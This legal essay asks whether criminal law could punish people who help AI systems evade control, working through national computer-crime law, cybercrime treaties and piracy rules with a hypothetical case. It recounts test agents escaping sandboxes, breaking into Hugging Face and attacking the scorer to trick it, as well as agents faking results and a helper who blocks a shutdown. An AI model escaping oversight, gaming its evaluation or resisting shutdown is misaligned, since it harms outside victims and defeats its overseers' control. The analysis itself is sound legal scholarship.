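# Could International Criminal Law Reach People Who Help AI Systems Evade Control?

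## The conduct at issue and the law that might reach it

International criminal law allows individuals, rather than states, to be tried for conduct that states jointly treat as criminal. It took shape at the trials of German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War, and its best-known offences are genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. No treaty in the field makes it a crime to help an artificial intelligence (AI) system escape control. Yet a person could give such help across several borders. An employee might copy a system onto a private server, or a backer might pay to keep one running after its developer has tried to stop it. A helper here is a person who gives an AI system the means to stay out of reach of those responsible for controlling it. The question is whether any court could try a helper under existing law, and for what offence.

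A helper causes or prolongs a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats loss of control and theft as separate emergencies, with one scenario in which a powerful system escapes its developer and another in which a foreign actor steals a model. But the system in the escape scenario can also persuade people to help it achieve its goals, and the escape would then have human participants whom a prosecutor could charge.

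### Model weights

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called model weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The model learns these weights from many examples during training, and their values determine how it behaves, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send questions and receive answers without holding a copy of the model.

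That arrangement gives a developer control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a model's host can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. Once someone else has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy, and deleting the original does not affect it. The new holder can run the model on private or rented machines, alter it, remove its safety training and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and a single stolen copy can start the same process.

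The holder still needs hardware. The NTIA noted that large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. Somebody therefore has to rent the machines and keep paying for them, so a sympathiser with money can matter as much as an engineer with access. The police may also have a building to search and a payment to trace.

Prosecutors could more easily bring a criminal charge over the copying of model weights than over the transfer of a company's know-how. Know-how is scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation. Copying weights happens at a particular time and place, and it may leave a record on both the sending and receiving computers.

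### Five kinds of people

The insider works for the developer and takes the weights without permission. An insider who sells them to a rival firm that keeps the model under firm control is a thief and perhaps a spy, but has not helped the system evade control, since people still control it. Prosecutors already handle related cases involving insiders. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a company conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, and the engineer was charged under ordinary national law with intercepting oral communications.

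An outsider may supply the computers or money that keep an AI system running when its developer wants it stopped, perhaps without ever having met anyone at the company. A data-centre firm that rents machines to a customer it knows nothing about does the same thing physically, so the case against the outsider depends almost entirely on what they knew.

Someone can block a shutdown without holding a copy of the AI system or spending any money. An administrator might refuse a lawful order to switch the system off, or an official might forbid the police to enter the data centre. Some of this conduct is a failure to act, which criminal courts punish less readily than an act, usually only where the accused had a duty to step in.

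A developer whose system escapes by accident has given it no such help and wants it back. Such escapes are no longer rare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that take actions on a computer on their own) acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that models had broken out of sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test them, before the case that made headlines.

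The last case is a publisher who lawfully releases weights for anyone to download. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way, through a file-sharing network that no single party controls. The technical result is the same as after a theft, because copies exist that nobody can recall. The difference is that the party entitled to release the weights chose to do so. A criminal offence of "putting model weights beyond recall" would cover Mistral's staff as well as the thief. A workable definition would also have to require something else, such as a lack of permission or defiance of a shutdown order.

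Of these five, the insider who puts a system beyond control, the knowing host, and the person who blocks a shutdown are helpers. The accidental developer and the lawful publisher are not, though a carelessly written law could easily cover them too.

### The July 2026 incident

In the best-documented loss of control to date, no one helped the AI models escape. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The models ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. They escaped the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest sequence of events.

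| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds an internal service that they had exploited earlier |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the public internet and shares them with other agents |
| 11–12 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect further credentials across four regions |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain administrator access to a research cluster |
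| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert sets off an investigation at OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its responsibility public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the loss of a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in its public models and datasets. OpenAI's August account adds that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained credentials to the company's messaging platform. An earlier notice from OpenAI (2026) says that agents also used four accounts on four other services. The agents seem to have been careful about damage. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reported a Hugging Face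 employee's remark that every destructive command to its cloud systems was a simulated run.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI did not know either. Citing the company's technical report, Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. No law obliged OpenAI to come forward. Booth notes that the new state laws in California and New York require disclosure only where an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

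METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which later took part in the attack. They found that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early reports had said that the agents were stealing the answers.

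Nobody told the models to break in. OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed", and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that "there was no human in the loop". Some sceptics quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) found the outcome unsurprising because people at OpenAI had chosen to switch safeguards off. Human decisions did come before the break-in, and national computer-crime law determines whether any of them creates liability. But none of the people who made those decisions was trying to put the models beyond the company's control.

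The incident is evidence that an AI system, once loose, can by itself enter a stranger's computers and take things nobody asked for. OpenAI still held the main model, so its staff could end the incident by stopping the test runs and quarantining the weights. If a helper had put a second copy on someone else's servers, stopping the company's own runs would not have been enough.

### The example case

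In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company believes that the company has no right to switch off its most capable model. Without permission, the engineer copies the weights to rented servers in another country and starts the system there. A sympathiser in a third country pays for the servers and holds the administrator passwords. The company finds out and demands a shutdown, but the sympathiser refuses. Some weeks later, the system breaks into hospital networks in a fourth country and disables them for several days, and some patients are seriously injured. Neither the engineer nor the sympathiser told the system to attack anything or wished anyone harm, and no government was involved.

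Four states are thus connected to the case: the engineer's state, the server state, the sympathiser's state and the hospital state. The engineer is an insider. The sympathiser pays for the system and blocks its shutdown.

In two variants, the two people do the same things and only the outcome changes. In the no-harm variant, the copy runs for months beyond the developer's control but never affects a hospital, so the only conduct left to punish is taking and sheltering the copy. In the mass-death variant, the failure spreads through the whole hospital system and several thousand patients die.

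### Three layers of law

Most criminal law is national. A parliament defines the offence, the police investigate and a national court tries the accused. Unauthorised access to computers, theft of trade secrets and some forms of reckless killing are crimes in many countries, and a prosecutor in the example case would look to those national laws first. Using them would be difficult because a state applies its criminal law chiefly to events on its own territory and to its own nationals, and the conduct in the example spans four states.

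Treaty crimes partly address that difficulty. These are offences that states agree by treaty to make punishable in their own national courts. For example, the Hague Convention of 1970 defines aircraft hijacking, requires each member state to punish it severely, and obliges a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite that person or to put the case before its own prosecutors. No international court takes part. The treaty binds only the states that joined it, and a hijacker normally faces a charge under a national statute passed to implement it.

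The core crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. International law binds individuals directly for these crimes, so permission under national law is no defence. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines all four, and the court can step in where national authorities are unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. The court tries only human beings, so neither the AI system nor the company could be a defendant. The definitions are hard to meet. A crime against humanity, for instance, requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

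One event can fall under several layers of law. In the mass-death variant, the state where the hospital is located might charge homicide, a cybercrime treaty might cover the break-in, and an ambitious prosecutor might argue for a crime against humanity. In the no-harm variant, the copying may well be theft or unauthorised access under national law, but sheltering an AI system is not in itself an international crime.

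### No punishment without an earlier law

States cannot close that gap retroactively. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty to which most states belong, forbids a conviction for an act that was not a crime under national or international law when the accused did it. Article 22 of the Rome Statute repeats this rule, known as *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without law), for the ICC. It also bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. The ban on analogy matters for helpers because the tempting arguments against them are analogies, such as the claim that sheltering a runaway AI system resembles sheltering a pirate crew or a terrorist cell.

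Courts have not always applied the rule so strictly. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war, although no earlier treaty had set a punishment for individuals who did so. The judges reasoned that the rule was a principle of justice, and that punishing men who must have known they were doing wrong was not unjust. Article 15 of the Covenant also allows punishment of acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. A helper's lawyer could make a strong case against relying on either, because Germany and most other states had renounced war by treaty by 1939, whereas no comparable treaty forbids anyone to host an AI system.

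A new law could still apply to only one of the two people in the example case. Suppose that the sympathiser's state made it a crime, from the start of 2028, to keep an AI system running despite a shutdown order. An engineer who copied the weights in 2027 and did nothing more could not be charged under that law. A sympathiser who was still paying for the servers in February 2028 could be, because those payments were made after the law took effect.

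### Five questions for a prosecutor

Whatever the layer of law, a prosecutor who took on the example case would have to answer the same questions.

1. What is the offence? The charge has to rest on a crime that existed at the time and whose definition fits what the engineer or the sympathiser did.
2. Who has the right to try it? Each of the four states has some connection with the case, and a state with none would need a special ground for acting.
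3. What links the person to the harm? The system chose the hospitals, so the prosecutor must show why its act counts against a human being who gave no such order.
4. What did the person know or intend? Lawyers call this the mental element, and it is awkward here because both people hoped that nobody would get hurt.
5. Can anyone make the arrest? The sympathiser lives in a state that may have no law against the conduct, and that state may refuse to hand the sympathiser over.

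## What national law and cybercrime treaties already cover

A prosecutor in the example case would begin with the copying, because the engineer took files without permission and most countries punish that in some form. Each later step is harder to prosecute. Paying for servers is lawful in itself, a private company's demand for a shutdown has no legal force of its own, and no human ordered the attack on the hospitals.

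### Copying the weights

The main American computer-crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written for a law firm's clients, lists the Act's central offences: intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, entering one with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending code to cause damage. Copying weights fits the first offence if the engineer was not authorised to enter the system that held them.

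Many engineers are authorised to access the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the CFAA did not cover a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. An engineer who worked with the weights every day could raise the same defence, but one who used a colleague's password to reach them could not.

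In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who uses a computer intending to gain access that they know is unauthorised. In 1999 the House of Lords applied the Act to a credit-card company employee who had permission to open some customer accounts but opened others.

Trade-secret law does not depend on how the engineer got in. Unreleased weights probably qualify as a trade secret, since much of their value depends on the developer keeping them to itself. But under the American offence, the thief must intend the secret to bring an economic benefit to someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be harmed. The intent to bring an economic benefit may be hard to prove, because the engineer in the example case wanted to keep a system running, not to sell it. A prosecutor could argue that the sympathiser gained free use of a very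 expensive product, but would have to persuade a jury that the engineer had this in mind. The same statute punishes anyone who knowingly receives or possesses a stolen trade secret with the same intent, so it could reach the sympathiser too.

### *United States v. Linwei Ding*

The closest precedent is the case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. It concerns the hardware and software used to train AI models, not the models' weights. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.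 While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding asked for a dismissal, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the statute doesn't require government sponsorship or coordination. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen material as thousands of pages of confidential information.

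On 20 August 2026 Chhabria threw out half of the verdict, the seven espionage convictions, because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). As proof, the prosecution had pointed to documents about replicating Google's platform for China's needs and to Ding's application to a talent programme that the Chinese government sponsored.

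The trade-secret convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller puts at $2,500 and Business Today at $25,000. By October he was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

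An espionage charge would fail in the example case because no government was involved. A trade-secret charge is more likely to succeed, but that offence concerns the injury to the company that owned the files, not the harm the stolen system might do to other people.

### Sending a model abroad

The engineer also moved the weights across a border, and a state can punish that as an illegal export if its export controls cover them. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first export control on advanced model weights, under which licence applications for most destinations faced a presumption of refusal. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) treats this control as an official finding that the spread of weights endangers national security, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

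Export law still applies in some cases. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, reports his statement that the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. A wilful breach of American export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for one count of trade-secret theft. An export charge would depend on whether officials had restricted the model before the engineer copied it.

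China may soon have a wider rule. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Once the list is final, an engineer at a Chinese company who acted as the engineer did in the example case could face an export charge, but someone who ran a published Chinese model abroad would not.

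### What national law leaves over

Each of these charges depends on a break-in, a stolen secret or a controlled export, not on sheltering an AI system. If the weights were lawfully obtained, most of the charges would not apply.

Suppose the sympathiser had downloaded a model whose weights the developer had published, and the developer later found the model dangerous and asked everyone to delete it. The sympathiser would not have broken into anyone's computer, the weights were no longer secret, and export rules usually exempt published technology. Keeping the model running might breach its licence, which is a matter for a civil court. A hospital or bank that had paid for a private copy would be in much the same position if it refused to switch it off.

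A court order could change this. A person who defies an order to shut a system down may be in contempt of court, which in many countries can lead to prison. But somebody must first bring the case in a court with jurisdiction over the sympathiser, and the system keeps running in the meantime. The offence would also be disobeying a judge, so the penalty would be the same for a runaway AI system as for any other machine.

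### When no human directed the break-in

Computer-crime law is least certain about the attack on the hospitals, the most serious event in the example case. Lawyers began arguing over this uncertainty in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without instructions. Days later Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed.

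Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA may already reach such events. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, and they suggest that a company might be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it a route to the internet. But the section also requires the accused to have *intentionally* entered a computer without authorisation, so recklessness about the entry is not enough. A company that built a sealed environment to contain its models did not intend them to enter anyone else's computer, even if the environment was badly built.

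The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not resolve this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done damage without further direction. He had written the program to enter other people's computers, and the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to do so, not that he intended harm. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) was a civil suit over a software update that a carmaker had deliberately sent to customers' vehicles. In both cases, a person chose to reach the affected computers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

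Academic lawyers were more doubtful about a prosecution. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because OpenAI would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Many courts use a lower standard for recklessness, consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a helper might meet that standard without coming close to meeting Calo's. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston said that OpenAI would be legally responsible for an employee who broke into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Several experts thought civil claims were more likely to succeed because the burden of proof is lower, but Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not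 take legal action for now.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Section 3ZA of the Act, which Parliament added in 2015, comes closer to such an offence. It covers unauthorised acts on a computer that cause serious damage to human welfare, or a significant risk of it. Recklessness about the damage is enough, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. But the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised, so a person with no idea that a system was attacking hospitals would escape this charge as well.

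The sympathiser's liability therefore depends heavily on when they learned of the attack. Neither the sympathiser nor the engineer knew of it when it began, so a computer-crime charge over the hospitals would probably fail against both. Once the sympathiser learned of it from the news or the server logs, however, keeping the administrator passwords and continuing to pay while the system disabled hospitals would be more than carelessness. A British prosecutor might argue that the sympathiser knowingly caused unauthorised acts to continue, though no court has tested this argument on an AI system.

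Defendants will also find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen such an incident. Calo told AFP, the news agency behind eNCA's report, that foreseeability should not be difficult to prove "now that it's begun to happen", and Mishcon de Reya expects the same. Proving it would not make up for the missing intent under the CFAA, but it would support a manslaughter charge in the mass-death variant, because many countries punish killing through gross carelessness or recklessness under laws that don't mention computers.

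Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order refers to people who "utilize" or "employ" AI for that purpose. It creates no new offence and doesn't help prosecutors pursue someone who only kept an AI system running.

### Bills in Washington and London

Some legislators want new offences. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for any person who violates the bans and pauses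 or attempts to circumvent them, and compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Of all the provisions in these bills, the circumvention clause comes closest to an offence of helping a system escape. It would probably cover a sympathiser who hid a banned system from the agency. But the permanent ban applies only to AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government, so a helper who sheltered a less capable model would not violate it. The summary lists resistance to shutdown as a dangerous capability that the agency is to have removed from AI systems, but it lists no separate offence for a human who blocks a shutdown.

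The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill has no prison terms, but a company that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, or up to $2 million a day for other violations. It generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The developer in the example case might well have to obey such an order, but the bill would not cover the sympathiser, who has no revenue from the system.

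Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is even less likely to become law. ControlAI, a campaigning organisation, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it without government backing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely pass. The bill would create criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, to support a ban on developing systems that can override or evade human authorities and so seriously damage national security.

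### The offences in the two cybercrime conventions

The four states in the example case have four different sets of offences under national law. Two treaties, both of which create treaty crimes, are meant to make such laws more alike. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in 2001. Countries well beyond Europe have joined the convention, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. The United Nations (UN) adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, but that treaty is not yet in force.

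*Jurisdictional Creep* (Scher-Zagier, 2025) compares the Budapest Convention and the UN cybercrime convention in detail. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to punish nine kinds of offence, from unauthorised access to large-scale copyright infringement. The UN negotiators kept the first eight, largely in the same order and words. They dropped copyright infringement and added the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering.

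| Conduct | Budapest Convention | UN convention | Fit with the example case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a computer without right and copying weights | Article 2 | Article 7 | Good, unless the engineer had a right of access |
| Damaging data or disabling hospital systems | Articles 4 and 5 | Articles 9 and 10 | The damage fits, but the offences require intent |
| Knowingly holding the proceeds of a cybercrime | None | Article 17 | Arguable against the sympathiser |
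| Intentionally aiding another person's offence | Article 11 | Article 19 | Depends on what the sympathiser knew of the theft |
| Keeping an AI system running after a shutdown demand | None | None | No offence |

The UN convention's article on money laundering comes nearest to an offence of sheltering. It covers a person who acquires, possesses or uses property while knowing that it came from a crime, and the convention defines property broadly enough to include intangible assets, so stolen weights could qualify. The sympathiser would then commit an offence by holding the copy, even in the no-harm variant. Nobody seems to have drafted the article with AI in mind, and a defence lawyer would argue that it concerns money and goods. The article also requires an earlier offence. If the engineer was authorised to open the files, there may have been no illegal access, and the weights would not be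 the proceeds of that crime.

Article 7 also lets states narrow the illegal-access offence by requiring that the intruder broke through security measures, or acted to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. Azerbaijan has done so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, and has also limited the offence of damaging data to cases of serious harm. The limit on illegal access would not protect an engineer who sincerely believed that the company had no right to switch off the model, because the engineer copied the model to obtain its weights.

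### Jurisdiction and extradition under the conventions

A state that joins the Budapest Convention must be able to try the listed offences when they are committed on its territory. It must also be able to try its own nationals for offences committed abroad, generally only if the act is a crime where it happened. In the example case, the engineer's state has jurisdiction over the copying, and the hospital state has jurisdiction over the attack. The sympathiser's state could prosecute the sympathiser if it could find an offence to charge.

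Article 22 of the UN convention also allows a state to try offences committed against its nationals anywhere in the world, which lawyers call passive personality jurisdiction. If a tourist from a fifth country were among the injured patients, that country could claim the case. Scher-Zagier thinks this addition is both unnecessary and dangerous, since jurisdiction based on territory and the offender's nationality already covers most cybercrime. In one of Scher-Zagier's examples, an American journalist reports on an American company's exposed database that contains data on Russian citizens, and Russia asks Turkey to arrest her while she is on holiday in Istanbul. The case of the injured patients supports the claim that the extra ground is unnecessary, because the prosecutor can already choose from four states with some connection to it but still lacks an offence to charge.

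Both treaties can serve as the legal basis for extradition between states that have no extradition agreement of their own. Both also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. Budapest further requires that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison in each state. A state that refuses to extradite solely because the suspect is its national must put the case before its own prosecutors if the other state requests it. The sympathiser could therefore face extradition for aiding unauthorised access, if the evidence allowed. Refusing the shutdown is not an offence under either treaty, so neither would oblige any state to act on it.

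States have also set their own conditions. Azerbaijan accepts the UN convention as a basis for extradition, while Vietnam does so only with states that do the same.

Investigators may find it easier to obtain evidence from another country than to extradite a suspect. The UN convention provides for help with electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime is not on the treaty's list. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objects to this threshold because Russia punishes criticism of the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison. Trade-secret theft would also meet the threshold in a country that punished it as heavily as the United States does. Investigators could then ask the country hosting the server for logs and payment records, whether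 or not they could extradite the sympathiser.

### How states negotiated the UN convention

Russia, which had refused to join the Budapest Convention, started the process in 2019 by sponsoring a General Assembly resolution for a new global cybercrime treaty. The resolution passed 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). The United States and the European Union opposed it. The pandemic delayed the drafting committee until 2021, and the talks ran until 2024.

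The main dispute was over scope. The United States, the European Union and their allies wanted a short list of crimes that people can commit only with computers, such as breaking into a network. Russia, the only state to submit a complete draft before the first substantive session, wanted to include a wide range of crimes that people can commit through computers, including by what they write. As Scher-Zagier recounts, its draft would have obliged every party to punish the "justification of terrorism", incitement to subversive activity, and the online humiliation of people for their ethnicity or religion. India proposed an offence of sending messages that cause "annoyance or inconvenience".

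States even disagreed over the title. The General Assembly's resolution had used the phrase "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", which suggested the broader treaty. The European Union asked for a footnote explaining that the committee's name did not settle the title, and the chair left the title out of several drafts. In February 2024 Russia and nearly 20 other states were still arguing for the longer version. The final text has a short title about cybercrime followed by a long one about crimes committed with technology systems. The chair separated the two with a semicolon at the last moment.

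The states that wanted a narrower treaty mostly prevailed on substance. The treaty leaves out the proposed speech offences and includes most of the Budapest Convention offences that the democracies wanted. Article 13 is still broad. It covers deceiving someone through a computer system so that a person loses property. Scher-Zagier traces the provision to a proposal by Singapore and warns that a court could stretch it to cover political boycotts.

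Human rights were harder to settle. Article 6 forbids using the convention to suppress freedoms such as expression, but FDD argues that governments can decide for themselves which international law applies, and that Article 5, on sovereignty and non-intervention, prevents other states from objecting. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, is more hopeful, seeing the wide range of signatures as a sign that the most suspicious governments now think the benefits of cooperation outweigh the risks. The United States backed the final text but conceded that the treaty could not prevent a state from persecuting journalists or dissidents.

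Security researchers had a narrower complaint, that Article 7 contains no exception for people who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do. In January 2024 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which represents 177 technology companies, asked negotiators to add "criminal intent" to every offence and to protect research done in good faith. The final text lets states require dishonest or criminal intent but does not oblige them to. FDD notes that AI developers also test their models with simulated attacks. People who deliberately test whether a model can escape would raise the same objection to an offence of helping an AI system evade control.

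The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database lists Canada, India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway among those that signed between July and September. The United States has not signed. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified, and the treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Russia plans to ratify only with reservations because it did not get the treaty it had asked for, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

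The argument over scope may reopen in January 2027, when governments meet to consider negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty that could add offences. Propp sees this as another opening for Russia's attempts to control information. The Budapest states used a protocol in 2003 to add offences for racist and xenophobic speech. The UN parties have yet to agree even on procedure. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that a session in January 2026 ended without agreement on what part civil-society groups may play in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

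## Why any state may try a pirate, and whether the reasoning fits AI

The two cybercrime conventions mainly give jurisdiction to states with some link to the offence. If the sympathiser in the example case travelled to a fifth country, with no servers, victims or nationals involved, its courts would probably need universal jurisdiction to try the case. This is a state's right to try a crime with which it has no link of territory, nationality or victim. Piracy is the oldest crime subject to universal jurisdiction and for centuries was the only one, so anyone who wants to extend it to helpers has to ask why states made an exception for pirates.

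### The definition in Article 101

Article 101 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy. The United States has not joined the convention, but its courts accept the article as the definition in international law, and a British statute reprints it. The main form of the offence is an illegal act of violence or detention, or an act of depredation (plunder), which the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit for private ends. The act must target another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or a ship, people or property in a place outside every state's jurisdiction.

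In the example case, the attack on the hospitals might count as violence because patients came to serious harm, even though nobody used physical force. Copying the weights is harder to call depredation because the company still has its own copy. The sympathiser is holding a model against its developer's wishes, but this isn't detention, which refers to holding people or ships.

The engineer could meet the requirement of private ends, although a defence lawyer might argue that acting from conviction and making no money is nothing like robbery. In 2013 a US appeals court ruled on Sea Shepherd, a group whose activists had rammed Japanese whaling ships and thrown glass containers of acid at them, and held that private ends include personal, moral and philosophical ones. On that reading, an end is private if the person is not acting for a state, and nobody in the example case is.

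The definition also requires a ship, and the example case doesn't involve one. Even at sea, the definition would often exclude insiders, because the attack has to come from one vessel against another. Sailors who seize their own ship are therefore not pirates, and neither were the gunmen who boarded the Italian cruise liner *Achille Lauro* as passengers and took it over in 1985. States filled that gap with a separate treaty in 1988. The engineer, who took the model from inside the company, is more like a mutineer than an attacker from another ship.

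Location is another reason the piracy rules don't fit AI. They apply on the high seas and in exclusive economic zones, which begin where a state's territorial waters end, 12 nautical miles out. Closer to shore, according to the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS*, the same attack is armed robbery against a ship, and the coastal state has the main responsibility for dealing with it. A rented server in a data centre is on land, where the local state's jurisdiction is even clearer.

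The sympathiser could move the servers onto a ship in mid-ocean. The crew running them would at least be on a private vessel, but the hospitals would still be on land, inside a state. Piracy might apply only if the system also attacked other ships, for instance by taking over their navigation. A prosecutor would then have to show that the crew, and not the software alone, had committed the attack.

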